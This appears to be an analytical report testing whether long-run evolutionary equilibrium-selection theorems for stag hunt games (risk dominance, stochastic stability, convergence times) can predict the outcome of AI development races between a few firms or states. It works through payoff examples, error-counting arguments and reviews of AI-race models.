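# Whether long-run evolutionary selection results apply to one-time AI races among a few actors

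## The inference to be tested and the game it starts from

Equilibrium selection is the part of game theory that deals with games with more than one stable outcome. The players' interests alone do not determine what they will do in these games, so theorists have proposed several rules for picking one stable outcome over another. One well-known group of results comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies players who interact repeatedly and adjust their behaviour by trial and error. Theorems published in 1993 show that under a wide range of such processes, the less risky of two stable outcomes prevails in the long run, even when the other would leave everyone better off.

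Competition between AI developers seems an obvious case to try this on. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development at the frontier so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival American firms voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) starts from that episode and the worry that a firm may expect its rivals to keep going if it slows down. If it is stable for all firms to show restraint and also stable for all to race, the 1993 theorems would seem to let an observer predict which outcome to expect without knowing much about the firms.

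### The stag hunt

The game is the stag hunt, also called the assurance game. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) traces the name to Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Each hunter in a group decides alone whether to help hunt a stag or to hunt hares. Anyone can catch a hare without help, but the stag hunt is more likely to succeed when more hunters take part. Scholars of international relations use the same structure to describe rivalries between states and call it the security dilemma.

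In the AI version, two actors, either companies or states, each choose between restraint (holding AI development to a safer pace) and racing (developing as fast as possible). Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Race** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The game is symmetric, so four payoffs describe it: *a* = 4 for each actor when both restrain, *b* = 0 for a lone restrainer, *c* = 3 for a lone racer and *d* = 2 for each when both race. The numbers come from van Damme (2002), *Strategic equilibrium*, which slightly modifies an example by the game theorist Robert Aumann. They are not based on measurements of AI, but they can be interpreted as an AI race. If both actors hold back, they share a safer technology. An actor who holds back alone loses the lead and still faces the danger the other creates. A lone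 racer gains the lead but shares that danger. If both race, they face the danger and neither gains the lead.

An action is a best reply if no other action would give the player more, given what the other player does. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's action is a best reply, so nobody gains by changing course alone. If the other actor restrains, restraint yields 4 and racing 3. If the other actor races, racing yields 2 and restraint 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria. An outcome in which only one actor races is not, because the restrainer would do better to race (2 instead of 0) and the racer would do better to restrain (4 instead of 3). More generally, both mutual outcomes are stable whenever *a* > *c* and *d* > *b*, and the game is a stag hunt if *a* > *d* as well. There is also an equilibrium in which both actors randomise, but a small change in what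 they expect of each other is enough to move them away from it.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used two criteria for choosing between equilibria like these. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more, so mutual restraint, which gives each player 4, payoff-dominates mutual racing, which gives each player 2. The second criterion, risk dominance, is for players who are unsure which equilibrium the other has in mind. In a symmetric two-player game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to take either action. Such a player expects ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2 from restraint and ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5 from racing, so mutual racing is risk-dominant.

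The same comparison works for any belief. Let *p* be the probability that an actor assigns to the other's restraint. Restraint is a best reply if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* ≥ *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*,

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ (*d* − *b*) / (*a* − *c* + *d* − *b*).

The right-hand side is the belief threshold. Here it is 2 / (1 + 2) = 2/3, so holding back makes sense only if an actor is at least two-thirds sure that the other will hold back too. An actor who races because it wrongly suspects the other of racing loses *a* − *c* = 1, and an actor who holds back because it wrongly trusts the other loses *d* − *b* = 2. Whenever *d* − *b* is larger than *a* − *c*, as it is here, the threshold is above one half and racing is risk dominant.

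Van Damme and Carlsson describe a bet that pays you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and costs you $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both accepting is an equilibrium, and the best one for both of you, but the threshold for accepting is a 90% chance that the stranger accepts too. They suspect that many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first.

Real rivals are seldom symmetric. For two players who differ, Harsanyi and Selten multiply the players' losses from deviating at each equilibrium and compare the products. Van Damme shows that this is equivalent to checking whether the two belief thresholds add up to more or less than one. For example, if one company would hold back only if it were 80% sure that its rival would too, and the rival needs to be only 10% sure, the thresholds add up to 0.9 and restraint is risk dominant. With more than two players, several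 ways of measuring risk that agree for a pair generally give different answers.

Racing is not risk-dominant in every stag hunt. If *a*, the value of mutual restraint, rises from 4 to 5, the threshold falls to 1/2. If *a* rises to 6, the threshold falls to 2/5, and restraint is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. With *a* still at 4, restraint also becomes risk-dominant if every racer loses a little more than half a unit, whatever the other actor does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing remain equilibria in all of these cases.

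When the two criteria conflict, as they do in the original example, Harsanyi and Selten gave precedence to payoff dominance, arguing that rational players can rely on collective rationality. Van Damme does not find their arguments fully convincing, partly because of a point Aumann made about talk. In the running example, an actor who intends to race still prefers the other to restrain (3 instead of 2), so it will promise restraint as readily as an honest actor would, and the promise carries no information. Harsanyi himself later gave up the preference for payoff dominance. *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi 1995) instead uses the strength of the players' incentives to estimate how likely each equilibrium is to emerge. Reasoning about rational players alone has thus not settled which equilibrium to select, and part of the appeal of the evolutionary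 theorems is that they derive the choice from a process of adjustment instead of postulating it.

### The inference in four steps

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows.

1. The AI race is a stag hunt.
2. Racing is risk dominant in that stag hunt.
3. Evolutionary theorems select the risk-dominant equilibrium.
4. So the AI race will end in racing.

Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and independently H. Peyton Young, proved the theorems in 1993. They showed that small random errors, given enough time, can determine which equilibrium a population plays. A student essay, *Nash equilibrium selection by convention* (Bokrantz, 2010), applies Young's model to a game with exactly the payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2. If players never err, early play influences which outcome becomes the convention. If they err rarely, the equilibrium that corresponds to mutual racing is selected in the long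 run, wherever play began.

This report tests only the claim about the theorems and how the conclusion uses it. The argument also assumes payoffs that make the race a stag hunt in which racing is risk dominant. We can grant that assumption for the sake of argument, but how contested it is still matters. If it is false, there is no choice between equilibria for the theorems to settle, or they may even favor the opposite outcome.

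### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

The main rival description is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Raising the lone racer's payoff from 3 to 5 turns the running example into one. Racing then yields more than restraint against both a restrainer (5 to 4) and a racer (2 to 0). The belief threshold becomes 2, which no probability can reach, so restraint is not a best reply even for a player who is certain the other will show restraint. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, so there is no question of which equilibrium will be selected.

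Much of the case for racing takes this form. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct that case as a prisoner's dilemma in order to reject it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could substitute for human thinking across most or all tasks. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also begins from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

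On the other side, Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. They argue that a technology powerful enough to give one state a decisive military advantage would also carry such risks of war, loss of control or concentrated power at home that no informed state would want to race alone. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both states restrain themselves, 1 each if both race, and 2 and 0 if only one races. In the printed matrix, the state that restrains itself gets the 2, which contradicts the text. If the racer gets the 2, as the argument requires, the belief threshold is only 1/9, so a state does better to restrain itself if it thinks the other is more than 1/9 likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman therefore accept that the race is a stag hunt but would reject the claim that racing is risk dominant. They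 make the same point in other terms when they argue that even very imperfect verification could make restraint sensible.

Several recent models contain both games, and the stakes determine which one applies. The simplest is in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025). Exactly one of two countries builds AGI first and receives *A*, while the other receives a smaller amount *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is less than one half. If either country races, both suffer a loss *K* from the danger. Racing against a restrained rival therefore raises a country's expected prize by *G* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but brings on the loss *K*. Racing against a rival that is already racing also gains *G*, but adds no further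 loss because the rival has already exposed both countries to the danger.

If *G* is larger than *K*, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If *G* is smaller, it is a stag hunt, and substituting the payoffs into the formula above gives a belief threshold of *G*/*K*. Suppose *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = ¼, so that *G* = 2. If the danger *K* is 1, racing is the only equilibrium. If *K* is 3, the threshold is 2/3, as in the running example. If *K* is 5, the threshold drops to 2/5 and restraint becomes risk dominant. In this model, then, the four-step inference applies only in a rather narrow range, where *K* is more than *G* but less than twice *G*. Below that range, racing follows without evolutionary theory, and above it the same theorems would favour restraint.

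Richer models show a similar pattern. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let two states differ in capability and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They find four possible situations, depending on how bad it would be to lose control of a superintelligent system. In one, both states pause willingly. In another, racing is the only stable outcome. In a third, the front-runner pauses while the laggard races. The fourth, which they call Trust, is the stag hunt. They think the room for a stable moratorium is limited at present, but they see signs that it is growing.

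In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms continuously choose how fast to move, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. The disaster becomes more likely as capabilities get further ahead of safety. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate risk both are equilibria, and at high risk racing no longer is. Faster progress in safety favours restraint, but the racing equilibrium persists even if safety research moves almost as fast as capabilities.

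A race can also have the payoffs of a third game, Deadlock. In each round of the race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development pays more whatever the other player does, and two unsafe players earn 2 each while two safe players earn 1 each. Mutual safety becomes the better outcome over the whole race only when the accumulated risk is counted and the maximum risk exceeds about 13%.

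Repetition can also restore a choice between equilibria that a single round lacks. Abraham and colleagues consider two countries that choose their pace each round until AGI arrives. If AGI is unlikely enough to arrive in any one round, and both countries do better in the meantime under mutual restraint than under mutual racing, the threat of permanent racing after a breach can sustain restraint even where the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma. Permanent racing also remains an equilibrium.

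The disagreement is thus largely about how bad a catastrophe would be, how likely racing makes it, and how much the winner gains. Nobody can read these off a payoff table, and the actors may judge them differently. But a race with two stable outcomes, of which racing is the less risky, is at least a real possibility, and for such a race it matters whether the long-run theorems apply.

Four checks bear on this inference. The first is time, since a long-run result is of little use if the race ends sooner, and Abraham and colleagues treat the arrival of AGI as a single event that ends the game. The second is whether the actors and their errors fit the theorems. A handful of companies and states may not behave like the populations in the theorems, and their departures from the best reply may not be the kind of random error that the proofs need. The third is irreversibility, because the theorems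 rely on play being able to leave each equilibrium and return to it, while some steps in AI development cannot be undone. The fourth is the starting point, which stops mattering in the long run but could decide the outcome of a short race.

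## What the long-run theorems prove and assume

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, a small group of mutants who do something else fares worse and dies out. In a stag hunt, both restraint and racing pass this test, so it can't be used to choose between them. The test also assumes that a mutation is a single event that the population has time to absorb. Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, pointed out that the test therefore doesn't capture how a system behaves over the long run when random shocks keep arriving, and they defined a kind of stability for that case.

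Foster and Young call a state stochastically stable if it keeps a positive share of the time as the shocks shrink toward zero. For example, a marble in a gently shaken tray with two dents mostly stays in whichever dent it is in, but once in a long while a run of shakes carries it over the ridge. It leaves the deeper dent less often. As the shaking gets gentler, the share of time it spends in the deeper dent approaches 100%, so only that dent is stochastically stable.

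Foster and Young's model applied random shocks to the population as a whole. It was a noisy version of the replicator dynamic, in which strategies with above-average payoffs spread. Imhof, in a later paper on such models, thinks it was probably the first of its kind in continuous time. Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, credits Foster and Young with bringing stochastic stability into evolutionary game theory. He attributes the next step to several papers from 1992 and 1993, which moved the noise into individual players' choices. This made it possible to measure how hard an equilibrium is to leave by counting the wrong choices needed to leave it.

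### The model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob

In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993), a fixed population of *N* players plays the same two-action game period after period. Within each period, they meet so often that luck in the matching averages out. The state of the process is *z*, the number of players who currently restrain, which ranges from 0 (everyone races) to *N* (everyone restrains).

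A restrainer faces *z* − 1 other restrainers and *N* − *z* racers. A racer faces *z* restrainers and *N* − *z* − 1 other racers. With the payoffs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* from the running example, their average earnings are

restrainers: [(*z* − 1)*a* + (*N* − *z*)*b*] / (*N* − 1)

racers: [*zc* + (*N* − *z* − 1)*d*] / (*N* − 1).

Players then move toward whichever action earned more. One player may switch or all of them may; the theorem needs only that the more successful action gains ground. The two averages are equal at the tipping point

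*z*\* = [*N*(*d* − *b*) + *a* − *d*] / (*a* − *c* + *d* − *b*).

From any state above *z*\*, restraint spreads until everyone restrains, and from any state below it, racing spreads until everyone races. These two sets of states are the basins of attraction of the two equilibria. If the model stopped here, the starting state alone would determine which equilibrium is reached.

After the adjustment, each player independently flips to the other action with a small probability ε, the error rate. A flip can represent a mistake, an experiment, or a newcomer who doesn't know the game replacing a player who leaves. Any number of players can flip at once, so the process can move from any state to any other in a single period, though most of these moves are extremely unlikely.

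A process like this never settles permanently in one state, but it has a unique stationary distribution, which gives the share of time it spends in each state over an infinitely long run. These shares don't depend on where play began. Kandori, Mailath and Rob proved that as ε approaches zero, the share of time spent at the equilibrium with the larger basin approaches one, unless the two basins are the same size.

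### Counting errors

If leaving one equilibrium requires three particular players to err in the same period, the probability is roughly ε³, and if leaving the other requires eight, it is roughly ε⁸. When ε is small, ε⁸ is negligible compared with ε³. Over a long run, moves from one equilibrium to the other must balance the moves back, so the process spends far more time at the equilibrium that is harder to leave. Blume gives the exact version for any two states A and B. The long-run share of time spent in A, divided by the share spent in B, equals the probability of going from B to A before returning to B, divided by the probability of going from A to B before returning to A.

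Kandori, Mailath and Rob introduce the idea with a dormitory of ten students, each of whom uses one of two kinds of computer. When two students meet, each gets 2 if both have the better system, 1 if both have the worse one, and nothing if their systems differ, because they can't work together on incompatible machines. From time to time, students replace their computers with whichever kind currently works best in the dormitory.

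Here *a* = 2, *b* = *c* = 0 and *d* = 1, so the tipping point is 11/3, or about 3.7. The better system takes over if it has four or more users and disappears if it has three or fewer. If all ten students in a dormitory have the worse system, four must choose the better one by mistake for it to take over. Once all ten have the better system, seven must choose the worse one by mistake to reverse the change. There are 210 ways to pick four students out of ten and 120 ways to pick seven, so at an error rate of 1 in 100, the probability per period is about two in a million for the four mistakes and about one in a trillion for the seven. In the long run, the students spend well over a million times as long with the better system as with the worse.

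The process favours the good outcome in this case because the better computer is also the safer purchase. Its worst case is the same as the other computer's, and it is worth buying with only a one-third chance that the next student has it too.

In the running example, rare errors favor racing over restraint in the long run. With *N* = 10 and the payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2, the tipping point is 22/3, or about 7.3, restraining players. If eight players restrain and two race, the restrainers average 3.11 and the racers 2.89, so restraint recovers. If seven restrain and three race, the restrainers average 2.67 and the racers 2.78, so restraint collapses. Three errors are therefore enough to end mutual restraint, while ending mutual racing takes eight. If everyone adjusts fully before the next round of errors, the long-run share of restraint divided by that of racing is close to 45ε⁸ / 120ε³, or ⅜ε⁵,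 which approaches zero as ε does.

The exact counts depend on a detail of the adjustment rule. If each player chose its best reply to the other nine, and kept its current choice when indifferent, the counts would be four and seven instead of three and eight, but racing would still win.

As the population grows, *z*\*/*N* approaches the belief threshold, (*d* − *b*) / (*a* − *c* + *d* − *b*). Restraint has the larger basin if this threshold is below one half, and racing does if it is above one half, so in a large population the equilibrium with the larger basin is the risk-dominant one. In a small population, the term *a* − *d* in the numerator of *z*\* can give racing the larger basin when the threshold is close to one half.

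With more than two equilibria, counting the errors needed for a single exit is not enough, because the route from one equilibrium to another that requires the fewest errors may pass through a third. The general method uses trees, each with one equilibrium as its root and one arrow out of every other equilibrium, so that every path leads to the root. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if it is the root of the tree whose arrows require the fewest errors in total. In the running example, each tree has only one arrow, and the arrow to racing requires three errors while the arrow to restraint requires eight.

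Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, analyzes three norms for property in marriage. Sole ownership by either spouse gives the owner 5 and the other 1, joint ownership gives each 3, and couples who cannot agree on a norm get nothing. Sole ownership by one spouse gives way to sole ownership by the other if one sixth of the owners' sex switch to that norm, and to joint ownership if a quarter switch to that instead. Joint ownership gives way only if three eighths of one sex depart from it. For a tree of transitions leading from the other two norms to joint ownership, the smallest sum of these fractions is 1/6 + 1/4 = 10/24. For either kind of sole ownership it is 1/6 + 3/8 = 13/24, so the process selects joint ownership.

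### Young's adaptive play

The players in the dormitory know how everyone is currently doing. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young 1993) assumes that players know less. The game recurs with different players each time, and a 1991 working paper by Young describes them as drawn at random from a large finite population. Each player looks at a random sample of *k* of the last *m* plays and chooses the best reply to that sample, but occasionally makes an error.

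The state of this process is the whole record of the last *m* plays. A convention is a record in which every play is the same equilibrium. Shalizi, reviewing Young's later book, describes this as everyone having made the same move "for as long as anyone can remember." If nobody errs, a convention is an absorbing state because every sample shows the same equilibrium, so every player repeats it.

Sampling only part of the record is more realistic, and it also lets players escape repeated failures to coordinate. In Bokrantz's example, two players each choose whether to yield, and both gain if exactly one does. If both always see the entire record, and it consists of failures in which they made the same choice, they reason identically and make the same choice again. With the payoffs that Bokrantz uses, no tie ever breaks the pattern, so they fail to coordinate forever. With partial samples, the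 two players can see different parts of the record and therefore make different choices.

In the running example, suppose that players remember twelve plays and sample five. Play begins in a convention of mutual restraint, and then one side races by mistake in two successive periods. A player on the other side who happens to sample both errors sees restraint in only three of five cases, less than the two-thirds it needs, so it races. While the two errors remain in memory, later players can sample them and race as well. Players on the first side then see this racing and respond in kind, and the record can fill with racing without any further mistakes. Leaving a convention of mutual racing takes four errors, because a player needs to see restraint in at least four of its five cases. Young calls the smallest number of errors on any path between two conventions the resistance of that move. The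 resistance is two from restraint to racing and four from racing to restraint, so racing prevails in the long run.

The same count explains the test for unequal rivals in the previous section, where one company would hold back only if it were 80% sure the other would too, while the other needed to be only 10% sure. If both companies start out restrained, the wary one switches to racing once just over 20% of its sample shows racing. If both start out racing, the trusting one switches to restraint once just over 10% shows restraint. Mutual racing is easier to leave, so restraint prevails. In general, restraint prevails if the two thresholds add up to less than one, because one minus the larger then exceeds the smaller. For two players with two actions each, Young's process thus agrees with risk dominance even when the players differ.

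The agreement doesn't extend to all games. In the following symmetric game, each cell gives the payoff of the player who chooses the row.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| **C** | 0 | 5 | 8 |

All three matching pairs are equilibria. Everyone playing C is the best outcome, and C risk-dominates each of the others in pairwise comparison. Moving from B to C requires 40% of a sample to be errors toward C, while moving directly back requires 60% to be errors toward B. But errors toward A also hurt anyone who plays C, while B earns 5 against both A and C, so players switch from C to B once 37.5% of the sample shows A. C is therefore easier to leave than B, and B is selected, even though nobody would stick with A for long. This matters for AI because actors there have more than two options. Root's model of the United States and China, for instance,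 includes sabotage.

Even with two actions, the result depends on how players sample. Bokrantz describes a variant by Sjaak Hurkens in which a player may draw the same past play more than once. Because one error can then fill an entire sample, one error is enough to leave either convention. Both conventions therefore occur a positive share of the time in the long run, and risk dominance no longer determines which one is selected.

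### What the proofs need

Kandori, Mailath and Rob name three hypotheses: inertia, myopia and mutation. The set-up includes other conditions, and an application to AI has to meet those too. The full list for this kind of model follows.

1. The same game recurs without end. Its payoffs stay fixed, and no outcome of any one play closes the series. The players themselves may change, as they do in Young's model.

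2. Players have some inertia. In Blume's version each player waits a random time for a revision opportunity and is stuck with its current action until then. In Young's 1996 model each repeats its last choice with a fixed probability. Partial sampling does a similar job in adaptive play. To see why something of the kind is useful, imagine two actors in the running example, one restraining and one racing, who both always reply to the other's last move. They would swap actions every period and never meet.

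3. Replies are short-sighted. A player picks what is best given current or recent play and doesn't try to steer what the others will do later. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, defends this on the ground that a single person in a large population can rarely change the course of events within a reasonable time. Young also names the exception: in villages, religious communities and small professional bodies, one prominent individual may be able to move everyone to a new norm quickly. Wallace and Young (2015), in a handbook chapter on the theory, say outright that its focus is on large populations rather than small numbers of players.

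4. Errors never stop, and one player's errors are independent of another's. Older refinements of Nash equilibrium also used small mistakes, but as Blume remarks, those existed only in the players' heads, as a way to test a plan. The errors in these models have to happen. Kandori, Mailath and Rob and Young both use uniform errors, which are equally likely whatever they cost. Other kinds of error can change which equilibrium wins.

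5. Every state can be reached from every other. Young's 1996 paper gets this from the errors, because there is always some chance that everyone errs at once. If errors could lead into a state but never out of it, the balance of moves back and forth that drives the result would break down.

6. Time goes to infinity before the error rate goes to zero.

The first five conditions describe facts about a world that someone could check by observation, but the sixth, which is easy to overlook, describes a mathematical procedure.

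### Which limit comes first

Suppose the ten players of the running example start in mutual restraint. As before, everyone adjusts fully each period, and then each player errs with probability ε. The two quantities of interest are the chance that play is still in the basin of restraint after a fixed number of periods, say 100, and the share of all periods that play spends in that basin if the game goes on forever.

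| Error rate | Chance of still being in the restraint basin after 100 periods | Share of an endless run in the restraint basin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.07% | about 1 in 190,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 98.9% | about 1 in 26 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.999% | about 1 in 2.7 million billion |

As errors become rarer, the values in the two columns move in opposite directions. The right-hand column shows the theorem's result. The theorem first lets time run to infinity at each error rate, so that the starting point no longer affects the result, and then takes the error rate toward zero. In that limit, restraint's share falls to zero.

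In the middle column, the date is fixed and the error rate ε falls. Play that starts at restraint can leave it only if at least three errors occur in the same period. If the probability of that in any one period is *q*, the probability that it happens within *T* periods is at most *T* × *q*. For any fixed *T*, this bound goes to zero as ε does, so in the limit play stays where it started. The same argument applies if play starts at mutual racing.

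Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. They give different results because a process with no errors differs in kind from one with very few. Blume shows that when ε is zero, a game with two strict equilibria has many stationary distributions, one for each equilibrium and every mixture of them, and the starting point determines which applies. With any positive ε there is only one. The theorem identifies the limit of this single distribution as ε approaches zero, which is one of the many stationary distributions at zero. This does not imply that a process with a tiny error rate reaches that limit soon.

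Binmore and Samuelson's *Muddling Through* (1994) distinguishes four time horizons. In the short run, a system has little chance to move away from where it began. In the medium run, it starts to respond to evolutionary pressure. In the long run, it may reach an equilibrium, but the initial conditions determine which one. History can be neglected only in the "ultralong run", because shocks then move the system between equilibria so often. Kandori, Mailath and Rob's "long-run equilibrium" belongs to this last horizon. Binmore and Samuelson therefore let time go to infinity before taking any other limit in their own model.

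Population size raises a similar problem. In lecture notes also called *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Sandholm sets out a theorem for a fixed time span and a population that grows large. With a probability close to one, the population follows a smooth, predictable path from wherever it started. In a stag hunt, a path that starts well inside one basin stays there. Sandholm stresses that this result cannot hold over an infinite horizon if errors allow every switch, because the process will then visit every state infinitely often. A large population therefore supports the long-run theorem only if time is also assumed to be unlimited.

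### The sense in which history drops out

The theorems addressed a problem that economists called path dependence. When people gain from doing what others do, early accidents can lock in a technology or custom that may not be the best available. Economists could then say only that the outcome depended on the starting point. Kandori, Mailath and Rob presented recurring errors as a remedy. The computers that the dormitory's students happen to own at first determine which system wins if there are no errors, but they have no effect on the long-run shares if errors keep occurring. The long-run outcome in Young's convention models is also independent of the starting point.

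The long-run theorems describe averages over time. A community in these models stays in one convention for a long time, then switches quickly to the other after a chance cluster of errors and stays there, rather than drifting gradually toward the selected equilibrium. Young's 2015 survey concludes that communities with little contact may follow different norms at the same moment, even if they are otherwise alike. An observer who visits one of them on a given day could well find the equilibrium that the theorem does not select, and would need to know the community's past to understand why.

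A race between AI developers is more like one community than an average over many. If it met the first five conditions and had the payoffs of the running example, the theorem implies that the developers would race for nearly all of an endless run. Estimating from this result the probability that companies now showing restraint will be racing by a particular year would also require specifying how often they reconsider, how often they err and how many years there are until then.

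## How long selection takes and how long a race lasts

A long-run result can help predict a short run if the process gets close to its long-run behaviour before the run ends. Kandori, Mailath and Rob calculated how long this takes with payoffs like those in their dormitory example. At an error rate of 10%, ten students who all own the worse computer take 78 periods on average to leave that equilibrium, while forty students take about 54,000.

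The switch to the better computer requires at least four of the ten students to err in the same period, which has a probability of 1.28%. An event with probability *q* per period takes 1/*q* periods to occur on average, so the expected wait is about 78 periods. Reversing the switch requires seven errors, for which the expected wait is about 110,000 periods. In a group this small, with errors this common, selection is fairly quick and the process still spends nearly all its time at the selected equilibrium.

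For this reason, Kandori, Mailath and Rob thought their analysis fit small groups best. The objection that the long run is too long for the theorems to matter is strongest for large populations, and only a few companies and states are competing to build advanced AI. But selection is also slow in small groups when errors are rare. At an error rate of 1%, the ten students would take about 500,000 periods to switch to the better computer.

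### Ten companies over twenty periods

Suppose the ten players in the running example are AI companies, with the same adjustment rule as before and an error rate of 5%. Mutual restraint ends when at least three companies err in the same period. The probability of this is 1.15% per period, so restraint lasts about 87 periods on average. Mutual racing ends when at least eight err in the same period, which takes about 600 million periods on average.

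The theorem's prediction comes from the ratio of these two waits, but an observer of a short race sees at most the beginning of one. If the companies start out restrained, the chance that restraint survives 20 periods is 0.9885²⁰, or about 79%. If they start out racing, they will almost certainly still be racing after 20 periods. That is no evidence for the theorem, because initial racing would also persist if the theorem selected restraint. For example, if the value of mutual restraint rises from 4 to 6, restraint becomes risk dominant and the theorem selects it. Leaving mutual racing then takes five simultaneous errors and about 16,000 periods, so the chance that initial racing survives 20 periods is still 99.9%.

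Over a short horizon, the theorem adds something only if the actors begin at the equilibrium it doesn't select. For selection to lead to racing, companies that are holding back must switch to racing in the time available.

How long restraint and racing last also depends on a seemingly minor modelling choice. Under the best-reply rule mentioned in the previous section, restraint ends after four errors instead of three. This extends its average duration to about 970 periods and raises its chance of surviving the first 20 periods to 98%. Racing ends more easily under this rule, but still takes about 12 million periods to do so.

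### Why large groups take so long

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, studied how these waits depend on who meets whom. In a large population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else (uniform matching), history largely determines play over any period of practical interest.

The reason is the law of large numbers. With an error rate of 10%, about a tenth of the students err in a typical period, but the better computer takes over only if roughly a third of them do. Among ten students, chance can easily produce four errors instead of one. Among a thousand, the share who err hardly ever strays far from a tenth. If *q* is the share that must err and ε is the error rate, the expected wait grows roughly like *e*^(*ND*), where *N* is the number of players and

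*D* = *q* ln(*q*/ε) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − ε)).

For the dormitory, *D* is about 0.2, so each additional student lengthens the wait by a little over a fifth. With 100 students, the wait is about 14 billion periods.

Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, makes the same point for a fixed population of size *N* and an error rate ε that shrinks toward zero. The wait is then of the order (1/ε)^((*N* − 1)*q*), which grows exponentially with *N*. He repeats Kandori, Mailath and Rob's example of the QWERTY keyboard. Many people regard the layout as inefficient, but it has so many users that individuals experimenting independently would not replace it within any reasonable time.

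### Players who watch only their neighbours

Ellison then placed the players around a circle, with each interacting only with the nearest few. In the simplest version, each player has one neighbour on either side. Suppose everyone in the running example is restrained and one player races by mistake. Each of its neighbours now faces one racer and one restrainer, so it expects 2.5 from racing and 2 from restraint, and it switches to racing at its next chance to revise. Two racers side by side don't switch back, because each has a racing neighbour. The restrained players on either side of the pair also face one racer and one restrainer each, so they switch too, and racing keeps spreading around the circle.

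A patch of restraint among racers, by contrast, shrinks. A player in this game shows restraint only if it sees at least two thirds of its neighbours doing so, which on this circle means both of them. The players at the edges of the patch each have a racer on one side, so they switch to racing.

One error is therefore enough to start the change, however many players there are. The change starts sooner on a larger circle, since errors can occur in more places at once. A rough estimate assumes a very long circle on which each player revises about once per period and errs with probability ε = 0.05. Two times out of three, a neighbour joins the first racer before that racer switches back, and the patch of racers then grows by about one player per period at each end. After *t* periods, the share of players that no patch has reached is about exp(−⅔ε*t*²), so half the players are racing after roughly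 five periods and 90% after a little more than eight. Under uniform matching, a population of that size would stay restrained for longer than anyone could observe.

If each player has *k* neighbours on either side, *k* adjacent racers are enough to start the spread. Weidenholzer puts the wait at no more than the order of (1/ε)^*k*, where the exponent does not depend on *N*. Ending mutual racing takes at least *N*/(*k* + 1) errors, because they must break up every cluster of *k* + 1 adjacent racers. The risk-dominant outcome is therefore the stochastically stable one whenever *N* is greater than (*k* + 1)².

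*Fast convergence in evolutionary models* (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof, 2016) describes Ellison's formal proof, which follows the same intuition. Ellison took a small stretch of the circle and assumed the worst case, in which nobody outside it ever uses the risk-dominant action. Even then, everyone in the stretch is very likely to be using that action after some fixed number of periods. The whole circle consists of many such stretches changing in parallel, and any contact between them only speeds up the change.

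Local contact can change which action wins as well as how fast it wins. In the three-action game of the previous section, B wins when players sample from the whole population, but C wins when they are on a circle with one neighbour on each side. If a single player on the circle switches from B to C by mistake, each neighbour then faces one B and one C, and C is the better response because it earns 6.5 while B earns 6. Anyone who uses the circle to estimate the speed of selection must therefore also use it to predict which action wins. In games with only two actions, both settings select the same action.

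The leading AI companies follow all their main rivals, so if four or five of them form the population, everyone is everyone else's neighbour, which is not much like the circle. This is uniform matching with a small *N*, where the wait may be short for a different reason. In the laboratory experiments in *Coordination and local interaction* (1998), players on a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant outcome of a three-player game, while fixed groups quickly settled on the payoff-dominant one.

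### Radius, coradius and small steps

*Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution* (Ellison, 2000) links which equilibrium is selected in the long run to how long selection takes. The radius of an equilibrium is the smallest number of errors that can take play out of its basin of attraction. The coradius is the smallest number of errors that can bring play to the equilibrium from whichever state requires the most.

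For ten players in the running example who switch to whichever action earned more, racing has a radius of eight and a coradius of three. An equilibrium whose radius exceeds its coradius is the stochastically stable one, and the expected time until play first reaches it is at most of order (1/ε)^coradius. The radius measures how long the equilibrium lasts once play reaches it.

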